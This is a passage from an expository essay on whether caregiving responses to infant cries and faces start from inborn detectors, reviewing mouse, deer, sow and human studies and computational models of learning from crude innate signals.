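where both inputs may depend on the gap g, and θ is a threshold. In naive virgins the inhibitory inputs weakened unusually strongly when the syllables kept repeating. A cell could therefore favour a certain rhythm because of how quickly its connections tire, without containing any description of a pup's call. Overall, excitation in the naive cortex was too narrowly tuned and inhibition was hardly tuned at all.

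Over several days with a mother and litter, the female mice's excitatory neurons came to respond to a wide range of gaps in the calls. Their inhibitory neurons became more selective, and so marked the limits of the range of acceptable calls. When the researchers played artificial calls with unusual rhythms during this period, the females' neurons and behaviour shifted to match, so the learning depended on which calls they had heard.

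Retrieval improved at the same time. According to *Mouse study suggests parental response to infant distress is innate*, an announcement by NICHD, the US institute that helped to fund the work, experienced females responded to 80% of typical calls, while novices at first responded to 33%. Both groups initially responded much less to calls that the researchers had sped up or slowed down. With time, even the novices responded to some of these altered calls up to 75% of the time.

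In mice, a single region of cortex seems to have an initial sensitivity to infant cries that experience then retunes. This is the closest counterpart in hearing to the idea that learning starts from an inborn template. For human faces, Morton and Johnson rejected a single device of this kind and proposed two separate mechanisms, CONSPEC and CONLERN, but hearing in mice may work differently.

It is also uncertain whether the initial sensitivity is innate. Every virgin mouse with no pup-care experience was once a pup in a litter, and could have heard its siblings call after its ears opened. Ruling this out would require rearing mice where they never hear a pup, as researchers have hatched chicks in the dark. Until someone does this, it is safer to describe the sensitivity as present before the animal has cared for pups than as innate.

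### What tells the mouse to learn

Oxytocin seems to help virgin female mice learn to respond to pup calls among the hundreds of sounds they hear in a cage. *Oxytocin* is a hormone best known for its role in breastfeeding, and it also acts as a signal between brain cells. Neurons in the hypothalamus release it. *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* reports that pup calls alone did not activate this area in virgins, but particular events during life with a mother and litter did, at moments when abandoned pups would be calling. The researchers suggest that these events pair the calls with a release of oxytocin in the auditory cortex. Over the following days, the cortex responded more and more strongly to pup calls, and this increase came before the virgins started retrieving pups.

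If that is right, oxytocin works much like the "learn now" signal that Morton and Johnson considered for faces, except that something about the situation other than the call triggers it. The effects of blocking the hormone fit this account. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team worked, reports that experienced females retrieved crying pups as little as 40% of the time when their oxytocin was blocked, compared with well over 80% normally. Without oxytocin, neurons also failed to respond to a broader range of calls, even after the females had watched mothers care for pups. Schiavo and colleagues found that females needed activity in the auditory cortex to learn particular features of a call, while oxytocin was involved in learning to retrieve more generally.

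A stronger response in the auditory cortex makes a pup's call more noticeable, but it doesn't explain why the mouse picks up the pup. The overall amount of activity also doesn't distinguish carers from non-carers. *Auditory Cortical Detection and Discrimination Correlates with Communicative Significance* reports that anaesthetised mothers and naive virgins produced about the same number of spikes in response to a pup call, although the mothers' responses generally peaked earlier and were more sharply timed.

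Most of these recordings also come from animals that could not move. Gross, in a doctoral thesis on pup retrieval, objects that studies of the change in the cortex held the mouse's head still, which is not how a mouse normally meets a pup. *Simultaneous Recordings of Neuronal Activities, Pup Calls, and Maternal Behaviors* (2026) reports that neurons in the auditory cortex were reliably active while freely moving mothers retrieved their pups. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* (2026) finds that experience changes the response to pup calls across the brain. The decision to retrieve may depend on areas outside the auditory cortex.

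### Care, neglect and attack

Females vary by degrees in how they respond to pup calls, although the retrieval experiments make it look as if a female either knows what a call means or does not. *Knowledge About Sounds* compares mothers with virgins that had spent one day or five days with pups. The mothers kept approaching a pup-like ultrasonic tone, and preferred it to other sounds without any training. Virgins with one day's experience retrieved pups only when they bumped into them. Virgins with five days' experience behaved in a way somewhere between these two groups.

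*Parental state dynamically reshapes auditory processing of offspring vocalizations in zebra finches* notes that virgin rodents rarely respond to signals from pups, and that some avoid or attack the pups.

How a mouse responds to pups depends heavily on its sex and mating history. Wu, Autry and colleagues reported in 2014 that virgin male mice typically attack pups, whereas sexually experienced males usually care for them. They identified a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that are active during parental care. When they switched these neurons on in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them. Destroying the neurons impaired care in both sexes.

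Virgin males that could not detect certain chemical signals cared for pups instead of attacking them. Aggression in virgin males must therefore depend heavily on smell, so we can't conclude that the cry alone provokes it. Still, a pup presents much the same sights, sounds and smells to a virgin male as to a father, but the two males are in different states when they perceive them.

Hormones and experience also interact. In *Familiarity with social sounds alters c-Fos expression in auditory cortex*, researchers gave some virgin female mice oestradiol, a hormone that is high around birth, and gave some experience with pups. They then played pup calls and measured a marker of recent activity in the *locus coeruleus*, a small brainstem structure that raises alertness. Activity and movement were highest in females with both the hormone and experience, and in females with neither. The first group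 knew the calls and was in a hormonal state suited to caring for pups, while the second had no experience of the calls. Perhaps the first group was ready to search for a pup and the second was only startled, in which case measuring arousal would not distinguish the two responses.

Mothers' responses also vary in larger animals. Collarini, Capponcelli and colleagues (2023), in *Sows’ Responses to Piglets in Distress*, studied sows on a farm near Turin. Isolation calls made the sows anxious. Lactating sows responded more to the calls of other sows' piglets than non-lactating sows did, and less aggressive mothers responded more than aggressive ones.

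An aggressive response to a cry may also protect the infant. Mule deer mothers sometimes aggressively approach a loudspeaker playing fawn calls, and deer defend their young vigorously against predators. The cry may prepare a mother to fight, in which case her target depends on what she finds when she arrives.

### Human parents and other adults

If human adults respond to cries because of a shared inborn mechanism, mothers in very different cultures should behave similarly. *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry* (Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues, 2017) compared 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries. It covered five kinds of response: showing affection, distracting the infant, feeding or changing it, talking to it, and picking it up and holding it. In every country, mothers preferred to pick up and hold their infant or to talk to it. Bornstein told Medical News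 Today that they typically did so within five seconds.

The team then looked for matching brain activity by scanning 43 first-time American mothers as they listened to their own infants, 44 experienced Chinese mothers as they listened to infant cries and other sounds, and 12 Italian women, some of them mothers. Cries activated areas involved in preparing to move, producing speech and processing sound. We would expect these areas to be active in someone about to pick up an infant or talk to it.

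Mothers in 11 countries could each have learned to respond in the same way, because all of them had already lived with an infant, and infants everywhere tend to stop crying when someone holds them. The data therefore do not establish that mothers' responses are "hard-wired", although the NIH, which employed Bornstein, described the findings as suggesting this.

Bornstein himself allowed for learning. In an article posted by IAIM (2018), an infant massage association, he said that the brains of the six Italian women who were not mothers reacted differently to crying. He thought a few months of experience, perhaps along with hormonal changes, could easily make mothers' brains especially sensitive to it. Six women are too few to show how non-mothers in general respond, but learning would produce a difference in this direction.

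Other evidence suggests that adults without children do pick out infant cries quickly. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, which can time a response to within a few milliseconds. Non-parents' brains responded differently to infant and adult cries between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the sound began, in areas involved in hearing, emotion and movement. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a universal "caregiving instinct".

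That name is too strong. Infants' cries are higher than adults', and the brain responds differently to sounds that differ in pitch whether or not it is preparing to care for anyone. The participants had also heard infants cry all their lives. The recordings do show that the brain quickly distinguishes infants' cries from adults'. This doesn't contradict the Italian result, because a non-parent might detect a cry as fast as a mother does and still process it differently afterwards.

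Learning matters for getting more information from a cry, such as whether the baby is in pain. In 2022 Corvin and colleagues tested whether adults can tell cries of pain from cries of mild discomfort. Participants first became familiar with one baby's discomfort cries, recorded at bath time. They then heard new cries from that baby and from another, some recorded during baths and some during vaccinations. People with no experience of babies did no better than chance. Parents of young babies and professional carers did well with the familiar baby, but only the parents of young babies could also identify pain in the unfamiliar baby's cries.

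Inexperienced adults could not recognise pain in the cries, which shows a limit on any inborn detector, because pain is where a fast and accurate response would help an infant most. However, the recordings were short, and an inexperienced adult at the bedside could also see the infant and notice if the crying went on.

Adults also have to learn whose cry they are hearing. *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries* explains that mothers learn to recognise their own infant's cry in the first few days after birth. Fathers who care for the infant do as well as mothers, and people without children can learn one baby's cry after brief exposure. But pain makes different infants' cries more alike, and neither people nor computer programs that had learned a baby's discomfort cries could reliably identify it from its pain cries. As with faces, the features that signal distress differ from those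 that identify the infant.

### Newborns that cry when others cry

Newborn humans often start crying when they hear another newborn cry. Newborns have very little experience, so this *contagious crying* is better evidence of an inborn response than any adult's reaction to a cry. Psychologists have treated it as an early form of empathy. A simpler explanation is that newborns cry at unpleasant noises, including cries.

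In 1971, Simner compared newborns' responses to another newborn's cry and to several other sounds. Martin and Clark added a recording of the infant's own cry in 1982, and Dondi, Simion and Caltran again compared responses to the two cries in 1999.

| Experiment | Sounds compared with another newborn's cry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simner | White noise of equal loudness, an artificial cry, the cry of a five-month-old | The newborn's cry caused the most crying |
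| Martin and Clark | The infant's own cry, an older child's cry, a young chimpanzee's cry | Calm newborns cried at another newborn's cry but hardly at the rest |
| Dondi and colleagues | The infant's own cry | Another's cry caused more facial distress and less sucking on a dummy |

Simner's results rule out loudness as the explanation. If harshness alone caused the distress, newborns should also have reacted to recordings of their own cries, because one newborn's cry should be about as harsh as another's. But an infant hears itself cry many times in its first day and may have got used to the sound. The experiments show that newborns distinguish between these sounds, but not that they understand that anyone else is upset.

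The newborns' responses were oddly specific compared with those of deer. A deer mother will approach the sound of a crying seal, but the newborns ignored a chimpanzee's cry. Its pitch may have been wrong for them, but nobody seems to have tested this by shifting the pitch, as Lingle and Riede did with their recordings.

Researchers have also asked whether contagious crying differs between girls and boys, since some theories hold that girls are born more interested in people. In an article published by GOOD, the neuroscientist Lise Eliot describes a 2026 meta-analysis in which she, Karson and colleagues combined nine experiments with 387 infants. An early study had found contagious crying slightly more often in girls, but the combined data gave no solid evidence of a difference. The analysis did not cover why infants cry when others do, so it doesn't help to decide whether they are responding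 with empathy or reacting to an unpleasant noise.

Infants still react to other infants' cries after the first days of life. Geangu, Benga and colleagues, in *Contagious crying beyond the first days of life*, played another infant's cry to infants aged one, three, six and nine months and recorded their voices and facial expressions. Vreden, Renner and colleagues, in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, studied infants in more than one culture, using heat-sensitive cameras to detect changes in skin temperature that may accompany emotion. They say it is still unclear whether infants respond to the emotion in a cry or to its unpleasant sound. Setionago (2025), in *Infrared imaging uncovers emotional sensitivity in 10-month-old babies*, reports that ten-month-olds had measurable emotional responses to their peers' distress, and takes this as compelling evidence that empathy begins in the first year.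 Ten-month-olds have had time to learn what accompanies crying, so the result is little evidence about newborns.

PsyPost's *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech* (2026) describes brain recordings from 25 infants, about two days old, that showed stronger responses to cries than to speech. The researchers excluded another 45 infants because they moved or cried or the equipment failed. Contagious crying was a major reason, so the infants who reacted most strongly were probably among those excluded.

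### An unpleasant sound that can be stopped in several ways

Newborns become distressed when they hear a cry, months before they could do anything to help, so in human development, at least, cries seem to be unpleasant before they act as calls for help. They remain unpleasant for adults, causing a burst of bodily arousal, and can badly distress parents who can't soothe their infant. The anxious sows suggest that cries may also be unpleasant for pigs.

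An unpleasant sound gives the listener a reason to stop it, but does not determine how. Suppose that a cry costs the listener c for each second it lasts. If act a ends the sound after Tₐ seconds and takes effort kₐ, the total reward is

R(a) = −(cTₐ + kₐ).

A listener that cared only about silence would usually walk away from a crying infant, because leaving the room takes seconds, while feeding or holding the infant may stop the crying only after a few minutes. Violence can also stop the crying in seconds, and doctors recognise prolonged crying as a common trigger for adults who shake a baby.

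Most parents go to the infant, so something else must affect the choice. We can represent it by adding a term bₐ for whatever else the listener gains or loses by the act, such as being close to the infant or seeing it comforted:

R(a) = bₐ − (cTₐ + kₐ).

Mating, hormones, experience and knowledge could all change bₐ while the detector stays the same. In a mother, bₐ makes approaching worthwhile even if the cry doesn't stop at once. Brain scans offer some support for a positive term like this. *A Scientometric Review of Infant Cry and Caregiver Responsiveness* reports that sights and sounds of infants increase activity in regions of parents' reward system that help motivate approach.

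*Assessing Mothers' Postpartum Depression From Their Infants' Cry Vocalizations* notes that depression after childbirth, which affects 10–15% of mothers in high-income countries, makes them less responsive to their infants' needs and less stimulated by their cries. Depression may therefore weaken the cry detector's effect as well as the wish to help.

Mice fit less well with the claim that a cry is first of all unpleasant. Most virgin mice with no experience of pups are indifferent to pup calls, whereas animals don't usually ignore a sound they dislike. Mother mice keep approaching a loudspeaker that continues to play infant calls, and so do deer. Going closer makes the sound louder, so an animal that only wanted relief from it should move away. The call seems to attract these mothers, and any unpleasantness must be weaker than the attraction.

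Observing how people respond to a crying infant can't fully separate the desire to stop the noise from the desire to help, because comforting the infant usually satisfies both. An experimenter could separate them by giving adults one button that silences the crying without helping the infant, and another that brings help while the sound continues. Someone who only dislikes the noise should press the first.

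## Computer models of learning from a crude detector

No experiment on animals has yet separated what an inborn detector contributes to learning from what ordinary experience would have taught anyway. In a computer model, a programmer can include the detector or leave it out. Such models can test whether a given amount of inborn information is enough to start learning, and whether learning can start without it, but they can't show what infants are born with.

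A crude detector can sometimes teach a system to do better than the detector itself. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem, because we would expect a trained system to be only as good as its training data. A short calculation shows when that expectation is correct.

### How a learner can outdo its teacher

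Suppose that 20% of the things an infant looks at are faces, and that an inborn detector fires at 70% of faces and 10% of other things. In 1,000 looks, we would expect these numbers:

| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Other things | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Only 140 of the 220 firings, or 64%, are correct, and the detector misses 60 faces.

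Now suppose that the detector trains a second system. For each picture x, the label y is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. A system that learns by reducing its average squared error, (y − ŷ)², will settle on an output ŷ equal to the average label for things that look like x. This average is the probability that the detector fires at them. Let q(x) be the true probability that something with this appearance is a face. If the detector fires at 70% of every kind of face and 10% of every kind of other thing, the system learns

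ŷ(x) = 0.7q(x) + 0.1[1 − q(x)] = 0.1 + 0.6q(x).

The output rises steadily with q(x), so the system ranks everything correctly by how likely it is to be a face. An obvious face gets 0.7 and an obvious non-face gets 0.1. A threshold halfway between them, at 0.4, picks out exactly the things that are more likely than not to be faces. The system also recognises obvious faces that the detector missed, because the misses lower its output for all faces equally and so don't affect the ranking.

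The detector's errors slow learning. It responds to about seven in ten similar faces and about one in ten similar non-faces, so the learner must average over many examples. The learner must also be able to tell faces from other things by their appearance.

The calculation holds only if the detector is equally likely to fire at any face, whatever it looks like, and equally likely to fire at any other thing. If the detector instead fires at every wall socket, because the holes look like eyes and a mouth, the system's output for sockets will approach 1, higher than for any real face, and further training will only reinforce this error. If the detector never fires at faces in profile, the system will learn to rate profiles as less face-like than ordinary objects.

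A real template will violate the condition to some extent, because it responds to appearance. A learner with sharp vision could easily distinguish a socket from a face, but if the detector's firings are its only labels, nothing trains it to rank the socket lower. The learner can correct such mistakes only if it has another source of information or relies on features that are mostly unrelated to what triggers the detector.

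### Three dots before birth

*Learning Innate Face Preferences* (Bednar and Miikkulainen, 2003) proposes that genes specify a simple generator of activity patterns rather than wiring up a face detector directly. These patterns train the visual cortex before birth in the same way that real sights train it afterwards. The generator might be in the brainstem, which sends waves of activity to the visual cortex during REM sleep, and developing embryos spend much of their time in what looks like REM sleep. When the model appeared, researchers had measured the timing of these waves but not their shape, so the idea that they contain face-like patterns was a guess.

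The model has sheets of units that stand for the retina, the relay in the thalamus, the primary visual cortex (V1) and a higher area that can come to respond to faces. Training works as follows:

1. The program draws about 11 blurred discs at random positions on the generator sheet. These stand for ordinary waves of spontaneous activity.
2. The activity spreads through the relay to V1. Nearby V1 units excite one another and more distant ones inhibit one another, so the activity settles into a few small patches.
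3. Connections between active units strengthen. After 10,000 rounds, different V1 units respond to edges at different angles, and the program fixes their connections.
4. The program now draws two triangles of dark dots in each round, each arranged like two eyes above a mouth and tilted at most slightly. The higher area learns from V1's responses for another 10,000 rounds.
5. The program raises the threshold of the higher area, so that only a close match will activate it.

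The learning in steps 3 and 4 follows a *Hebbian* rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. If a unit has activity y and receives activity xᵢ through a connection of strength wᵢ, the new strength is

wᵢ′ = (wᵢ + αyxᵢ) / Σⱼ(wⱼ + αyxⱼ),

where α is the learning rate. The division keeps the total strength constant, so a connection that is often active gains at the expense of the others. No step requires a label.

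This method avoids a serious problem with direct wiring. To detect three dots, a unit in the higher area must connect to V1 units that respond to the right edges in the right places. The layout of those units emerges only during training, so the connections would be hard for genes to specify in advance. With the generator, genes only have to specify the pattern, and learning finds the units that respond to it.

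Bednar and Miikkulainen tested the trained model on copies of the drawings that experimenters had shown to newborns. They assumed that a newborn prefers a pattern that activates the higher area over one that activates only V1, unless the V1 activity is exceptionally strong. The table compares the model's responses with some of the newborn results.

| What newborns preferred | Activity in the model's higher area | Activity in the model's V1 |
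|---|---|---|
| A face to scrambled features, and scrambled features to a blank outline (Johnson and colleagues) | 5.8, 0 and 0 | 927, 1,094 and 275 |
| A checkerboard to a face (Johnson and Morton) | 0 and 5.8 | 2,728 and 927 |
| Upright squares to the same squares upside down (Valenza and colleagues) | 8.3 and 0 | 2,154 and 2,164 |
| Upright squares to more visible upside-down ones (Valenza and colleagues) | 8.3 and 0 | 2,154 and 2,244 |
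| Neither upright nor upside-down blobs without an outline (Simion and colleagues) | 11.9 and 0 | 601 and 621 |

The model matched every significant preference that Bednar and Miikkulainen compared, and it reproduced the original result of Goren, Sarty and Wu. The last row is a mismatch, because the model prefers the upright blobs. Bednar and Miikkulainen suggest that the newborns in that row's experiment, who were one to six days old, had already learned to expect an outline around a face. If so, younger newborns should prefer the upright blobs.

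The agreement is impressive for such a simple training pattern, but it depends partly on the rule for turning activity into a preference. Without that rule's exception for very strong V1 activity, the model would have got the checkerboard wrong. The model also predicts that newborns will prefer three dots arranged like a face to an equally top-heavy pattern with both "eyes" pushed to one side. Turati and colleagues' small experiment with similar patterns found no significant preference, which is mild evidence against the model.

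The model also responded to photographs, although its training included none. The higher area became active for 91% of 150 photographs of men's faces and 4.3% of 348 presentations of natural scenes. If a detector had these rates and faces made up a fifth of its input, about 84% of its responses would be correct. But the men posed against blank backgrounds, and landscapes are easier to reject than the objects in a nursery. The model also responded to the faces of dogs and monkeys and to accidental arrangements of three patches, and it often missed faces with glasses or with hair near the eyes.

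In related simulations with nine training patterns, any pattern about the size of a face made the model somewhat selective for real faces, but the three-dot pattern matched the newborn data best. Patterns that matched only a small feature, such as the size of an eye, produced no preference for faces.

The model also challenges the division between CONSPEC and CONLERN, because the same tissue that prefers three dots can go on to learn real faces. In preliminary simulations, prenatal training made this later learning faster and more reliable. The model's response to schematic drawings weakened as it learned real faces, which could explain why infants stop tracking drawings after the first month or so. That would remove one of Morton and Johnson's reasons for proposing two systems. But chicks kept their preference for hens after losing the tissue they needed for imprinting, so in chicks at least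 the two functions must be partly separate.

*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) extends the idea of prenatal training to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. If the claim in its title is right, Bednar and Miikkulainen's general proposal doesn't depend on the details of their brain-like model. Only recordings can show whether a human fetus's spontaneous activity contains anything like three dots.

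### From moving hands to the direction of gaze

Hands are harder to learn than faces because they change shape constantly and rarely stand out in a scene. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes the program that learns to find hands from "mover" events. The program used about 65 minutes of unlabeled video of people walking around, gesturing and moving objects.

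The program divides each frame into small square cells. It registers a mover event if a cell stays unchanged for at least two seconds, something moves in and out within a second, and the cell then stays still for another two seconds but looks different from before. A hand that puts a cup on a table produces this sequence, and the program can detect it without being able to recognize hands, cups or even objects in general.

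It cuts out a patch of the picture around each event and follows it for two seconds to collect more views. Of the 2,500 patches it gathered, 64.7% showed hands. This is almost the same as the share of correct firings in the calculation above, but only by coincidence. Ullman and colleagues compared this result with results from more general cues.

| Cue for choosing patches | Share of 2,500 patches that showed hands |
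|---|---|
| Regions likely to contain some object | 0.2% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

They then trained a classifier to distinguish these patches from others taken nearby. At first, 97% of its detections were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos. The pattern of errors fits the independence condition. Most of the false alarms disappeared, probably because the wrong patches looked too varied for the classifier to learn them as a type. The misses remained because the mover cue misses hands that aren't handling anything, and the classifier learned mainly what grasping hands look like.

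The program's second classifier fixed this problem by finding hands from their position relative to the face, shoulders and arms. If a hand had an unfamiliar shape but was in a familiar position, the second classifier could find it and pass it to the first as a new example. If the hand looked familiar but was in an unfamiliar position, the first could do the same for the second. After three rounds of this exchange, the program performed nearly as well as one trained on hands that people had labelled.

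Mover events also taught the program to judge where someone is looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it. At the start of each event, the program found the person's face and recorded the direction from the face to the object. To judge a new face, it found the ten most similar faces in its records and averaged their directions gₖ, giving more weight sₖ to those that looked more alike:

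ĝ = Σsₖgₖ / Σsₖ.

Ullman and colleagues trained the program on seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on each person once. It was nearly as accurate as two adults who judged the same pictures of faces. The final test used 807 of 887 pictures. It left out some of the hardest cases, because the researchers removed pictures in which the program couldn't find the face or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees.

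The results show that a simple cue can start a chain of learning that leads to a skill as subtle as reading gaze, but the program had considerable help. A fixed camera filmed the actors, whereas an infant's own movements make the whole scene shift. The program also had a built-in face detector and a method for tracing connections between body parts. The researchers leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them early.

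The model predicts that infants who often saw a machine pick things up and put them down would come to treat it rather like a hand. Ullman and colleagues expect the same of monkeys, whose brain regions for hands might begin to respond to the machine.

### Inborn training signals in general

Marblestone and colleagues generalize the hand program into a theory of how the brain learns. In machine learning, a *cost function* measures how badly a network performs, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. In their theory, the brain uses many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as the animal grows. An inborn detector could supply one early in life. A face detector, for example, might respond to two dark dots above a line. Once a network has learned faces from this signal, its output could help train another network, perhaps for facial expressions.

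They argue that such signals are necessary because general learning methods pick up whatever is statistically prominent, which isn't always what matters to the animal. Hands take up little of the visual field, but an infant that ignores them will learn little about what people do. Specifying a cost function may also take far less genetic information than specifying the finished circuit.

Their answer to the chicken-and-egg problem is that the trained system can use cues that the detector doesn't, such as a hand's appearance instead of its motion, and that several systems using different cues can then correct one another. Both happen in the hand program, but neither is guaranteed for faces, because an inborn template and a learned representation both depend on how a face looks. A voice or a touch might provide the independent evidence that a purely visual system lacks.

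In this theory, a detector could influence what the learner sees, supply labels or provide reward. Marblestone and colleagues offer the theory as a sketch to guide research, and the hand program is their main evidence that it can work.

*The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack, 2020) reviews what machine learning could take from infants. It distinguishes an inborn bias, which is part of the learning mechanism, from inborn knowledge, which the mechanism receives as input. It counts newborns' attraction to top-heavy patterns as a bias. The distinction is less clear in Bednar and Miikkulainen's model, where the inborn information arrives as input but leaves the model with a bias.

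The general methods that Ullman and colleagues tested in 2012 couldn't discover hands. Researchers have since trained much larger networks on far more data, so the claim that no general method can do this needs updating. The remaining argument for an inborn cue is that it may let a learner manage with less experience. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) pursue this argument for current AI models. They start by observing that infants learn complex aspects of a scene, including causes and likely consequences, often from few examples and with little supervision. They study what early concepts contribute to later learning, so their argument doesn't establish that the first of those concepts needs an inborn detector.

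### Face responses without a face template

A model that contains nothing specific to faces can still respond more strongly to a face-like pattern. In 2002 Acerra and colleagues built a model of newborn V1 from fixed edge filters. It responded slightly more to one of Valenza and colleagues' upright patterns than to the upside-down version. Bednar and Miikkulainen explain that the two versions differed only in the placement of the features inside the outline, so the spacing between features and outline was more regular in the upright one. They doubt that the model would respond the same way to Johnson and colleagues' drawings, where the spacing is irregular. Still, the result shows that the effect of a small difference between two drawings can be mistaken for evidence of a face template.

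Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, removed learning as well. They took AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that passes a picture through layers of small filters, and set all its connections at random. In the last filter layer, an average of about 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces. At their significance threshold, chance alone would produce no more than about 43. The units also responded more to new faces than to other objects, and less to upside-down faces than to upright ones.

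A layered network with random connections will contain some face-selective units by chance. This may help to explain the face-selective neurons that Kobylkov, Vallortigara and colleagues found in chicks that had never seen a face, since such cells need not come from an inborn template. Random connections also produce units selective for other things. In one set of results, Baek and colleagues report 465 units selective for faces and 772 selective for horns. When they tested pictures from 1,000 categories, they found selective units for 39 of them, including a kind of daisy. Categories whose pictures produced tightly clustered responses in the network tended to have more selective units, and they think faces have many because their layout is simple.

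Newly hatched chicks approach faces, so something in a chick must connect its face cells, and not its cells for daisies, to its behaviour. In Baek's experiment, the researchers made this connection themselves. They found the face units by showing the network pictures they had already sorted, then trained a separate classifier on the units' responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures. An animal's genes couldn't pick out the right cells this way, because random wiring puts those cells in different places in each individual.

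Baek and colleagues also trained some of the networks on pictures. The face units became less selective if the pictures included no recognisable faces, and more selective if faces were added. The drop in selectivity resembles what happened to the monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised without faces. It suggests that the monkeys' lack of face patches after a year of deprivation is weak evidence about their brains at birth.

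Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, tested whether experience with objects is enough to prepare a network to process faces. They took five networks that had learned to classify objects and kept all the connections fixed except those in the final layer, which they trained to distinguish about 13,000 pictures of faces from a similar number of pictures of objects. All five networks reached over 97% accuracy on new pictures.

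The networks also made some of the same mistakes as people. They classified 13–20% of pictures of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5–7% of ordinary objects. Turning pictures upside down lowered the networks' accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points for faces but did not lower it for objects. Zhao and colleagues report that other networks with the same kind of preparation could learn to identify 1,000 individual people.

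These results count against the idea that recognising faces requires a system designed for faces. They are weaker evidence about how much experience of faces the networks needed. The final layer was trained on thousands of labelled faces, and if most were upright, this training alone could explain the difficulty with upside-down ones. Zhao and colleagues also say that all human faces were blurred in the initial training pictures, which came from a collection called ImageNet. Baek and colleagues describe the original ImageNet as containing faces but no category for them. The claim that the initial training included no faces therefore depends on which version of ImageNet the networks' makers used.

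The labels are more important for the question of an inborn detector. People labelled which pictures were faces for Zhao's networks, but nobody does this for a newborn. The experiment shows that a learner with good general vision needs little more than a label to recognise faces. A crude inborn detector could supply that label, so the result is compatible with the theory that newborns have one.

### Chicks and machines raised in the same world

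Most comparisons between networks and animals are unfair because the network was trained on millions of pictures and the animal had different experiences. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood have tried to fix this by controlling everything that newly hatched chicks see. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a chick reared with a single object, seen from a limited range of angles, can later recognise it from new ones. Machine-learning systems at the time typically needed thousands or millions of labelled pictures to learn to recognise objects.

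*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compared chicks with simulated animals raised in matching environments. Each simulated animal had a visual network and had to learn, without labels, both what an object looked like and how to respond to it. The paper reported that 87% of the chicks learned to recognise their object despite large changes in its appearance, compared with 5% of the simulated animals.

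Vision alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the chicks and the machines. Earlier work had shown that visual networks like the ones in these machines could learn to recognise an object across changes of view when trained in the same surroundings. The machines must have had trouble learning such features while also learning how to act, or using them to guide their behaviour. A chick doesn't have this trouble, because it is born with a strong tendency to approach and stay near whatever it imprints on. But the machines differed from chicks in so many ways that we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered, and the lack of an inborn social drive is only one possibility. The algorithms are also several years old, and newer ones might do better.

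The Woods' chicks also show that an animal can learn an object well without a template for it, because the objects they learned, like the boxes in older imprinting experiments, were not hens.

### What recognition leaves open about reward

Bednar and Miikkulainen's model shows that three-dot patterns and a general learning rule are enough to produce a preference much like a newborn's. Ullman's program shows that a cue that resembles its target even less can be enough to start learning about hands. The networks trained on objects show that a learner can recognize faces without a face template if it gets labels from somewhere else, and the untrained networks show that a brain could contain face-selective cells without such a template.

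None of these programs developed any motivation. Bednar and Miikkulainen treated activity in their model as attention, Ullman's program used mover events only as a teaching signal, and Zhao's networks sorted pictures. Recognising faces doesn't determine their value to the learner, so two programs could recognise them equally well while one tried to bring them into view and the other avoided them. Something else has to assign a value to the learned concept, and an inborn face detector might do so.

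But faces could also get their value from another inborn reward. Milk, warmth and touch are rewarding from the start, and infants usually see a face when they receive them, so ordinary learning could make faces rewarding even to an infant with no face template. Such learning would also explain why Arcaro and colleagues' face-deprived monkeys preferred to look at hands, a preference no one attributes to an inborn hand detector.

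## How a fixed detector could attach reward to a learned concept

People react strongly to many things that no inborn circuit could recognise. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. An acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics, and the listener feels stung when he realises it implies that she thinks he is stupid. The listener's understanding of Rita, of politics and of what people imply consists of patterns his cortex learned during his life. Byrnes thinks the sting comes from inborn circuitry in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which contains no information about any of these things.

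Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. He thinks the cortex starts out knowing nothing and fills up with unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Vision and hearing have their usual places in the brain, but that doesn't help much. Hearing that Xiu finds you cute may feel very different from hearing that Fang does, even though both involve the same kinds of information.

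Genes can't wire the right neurons to the right reaction in advance. If the animal learns the connection instead, something has to produce the label or reward that learning needs.

The problem arises in this form only if the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, an assumption Byrnes admits a critic could reject. For faces, there is some evidence against it. Chicks that have never seen a face have forebrain cells that respond to faces, and people blind from birth have a face area in the usual place. If such cells formed in predictable positions, genes might be able to connect them directly to a reward. Such a direct connection is much harder to imagine for Rita's opinion of the listener.

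### What genes can reach

In a 2022 essay on the genome, Alex Turner draws an analogy with engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. Once trained, the AI's network will probably contain some concept of a tree, but nobody can write a program before training that will find it. Turner argues that genes likewise can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and then makes the person afraid. He says the same of thinking about one's family or noticing that someone is running a scam.

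Turner has no objection to a gene-specified detector that reads the retina, whose layout is predictable, and releases reward at the sight of a cute face. He concludes that genes specify fairly simple machinery, and that most human values develop as this machinery interacts with learning.

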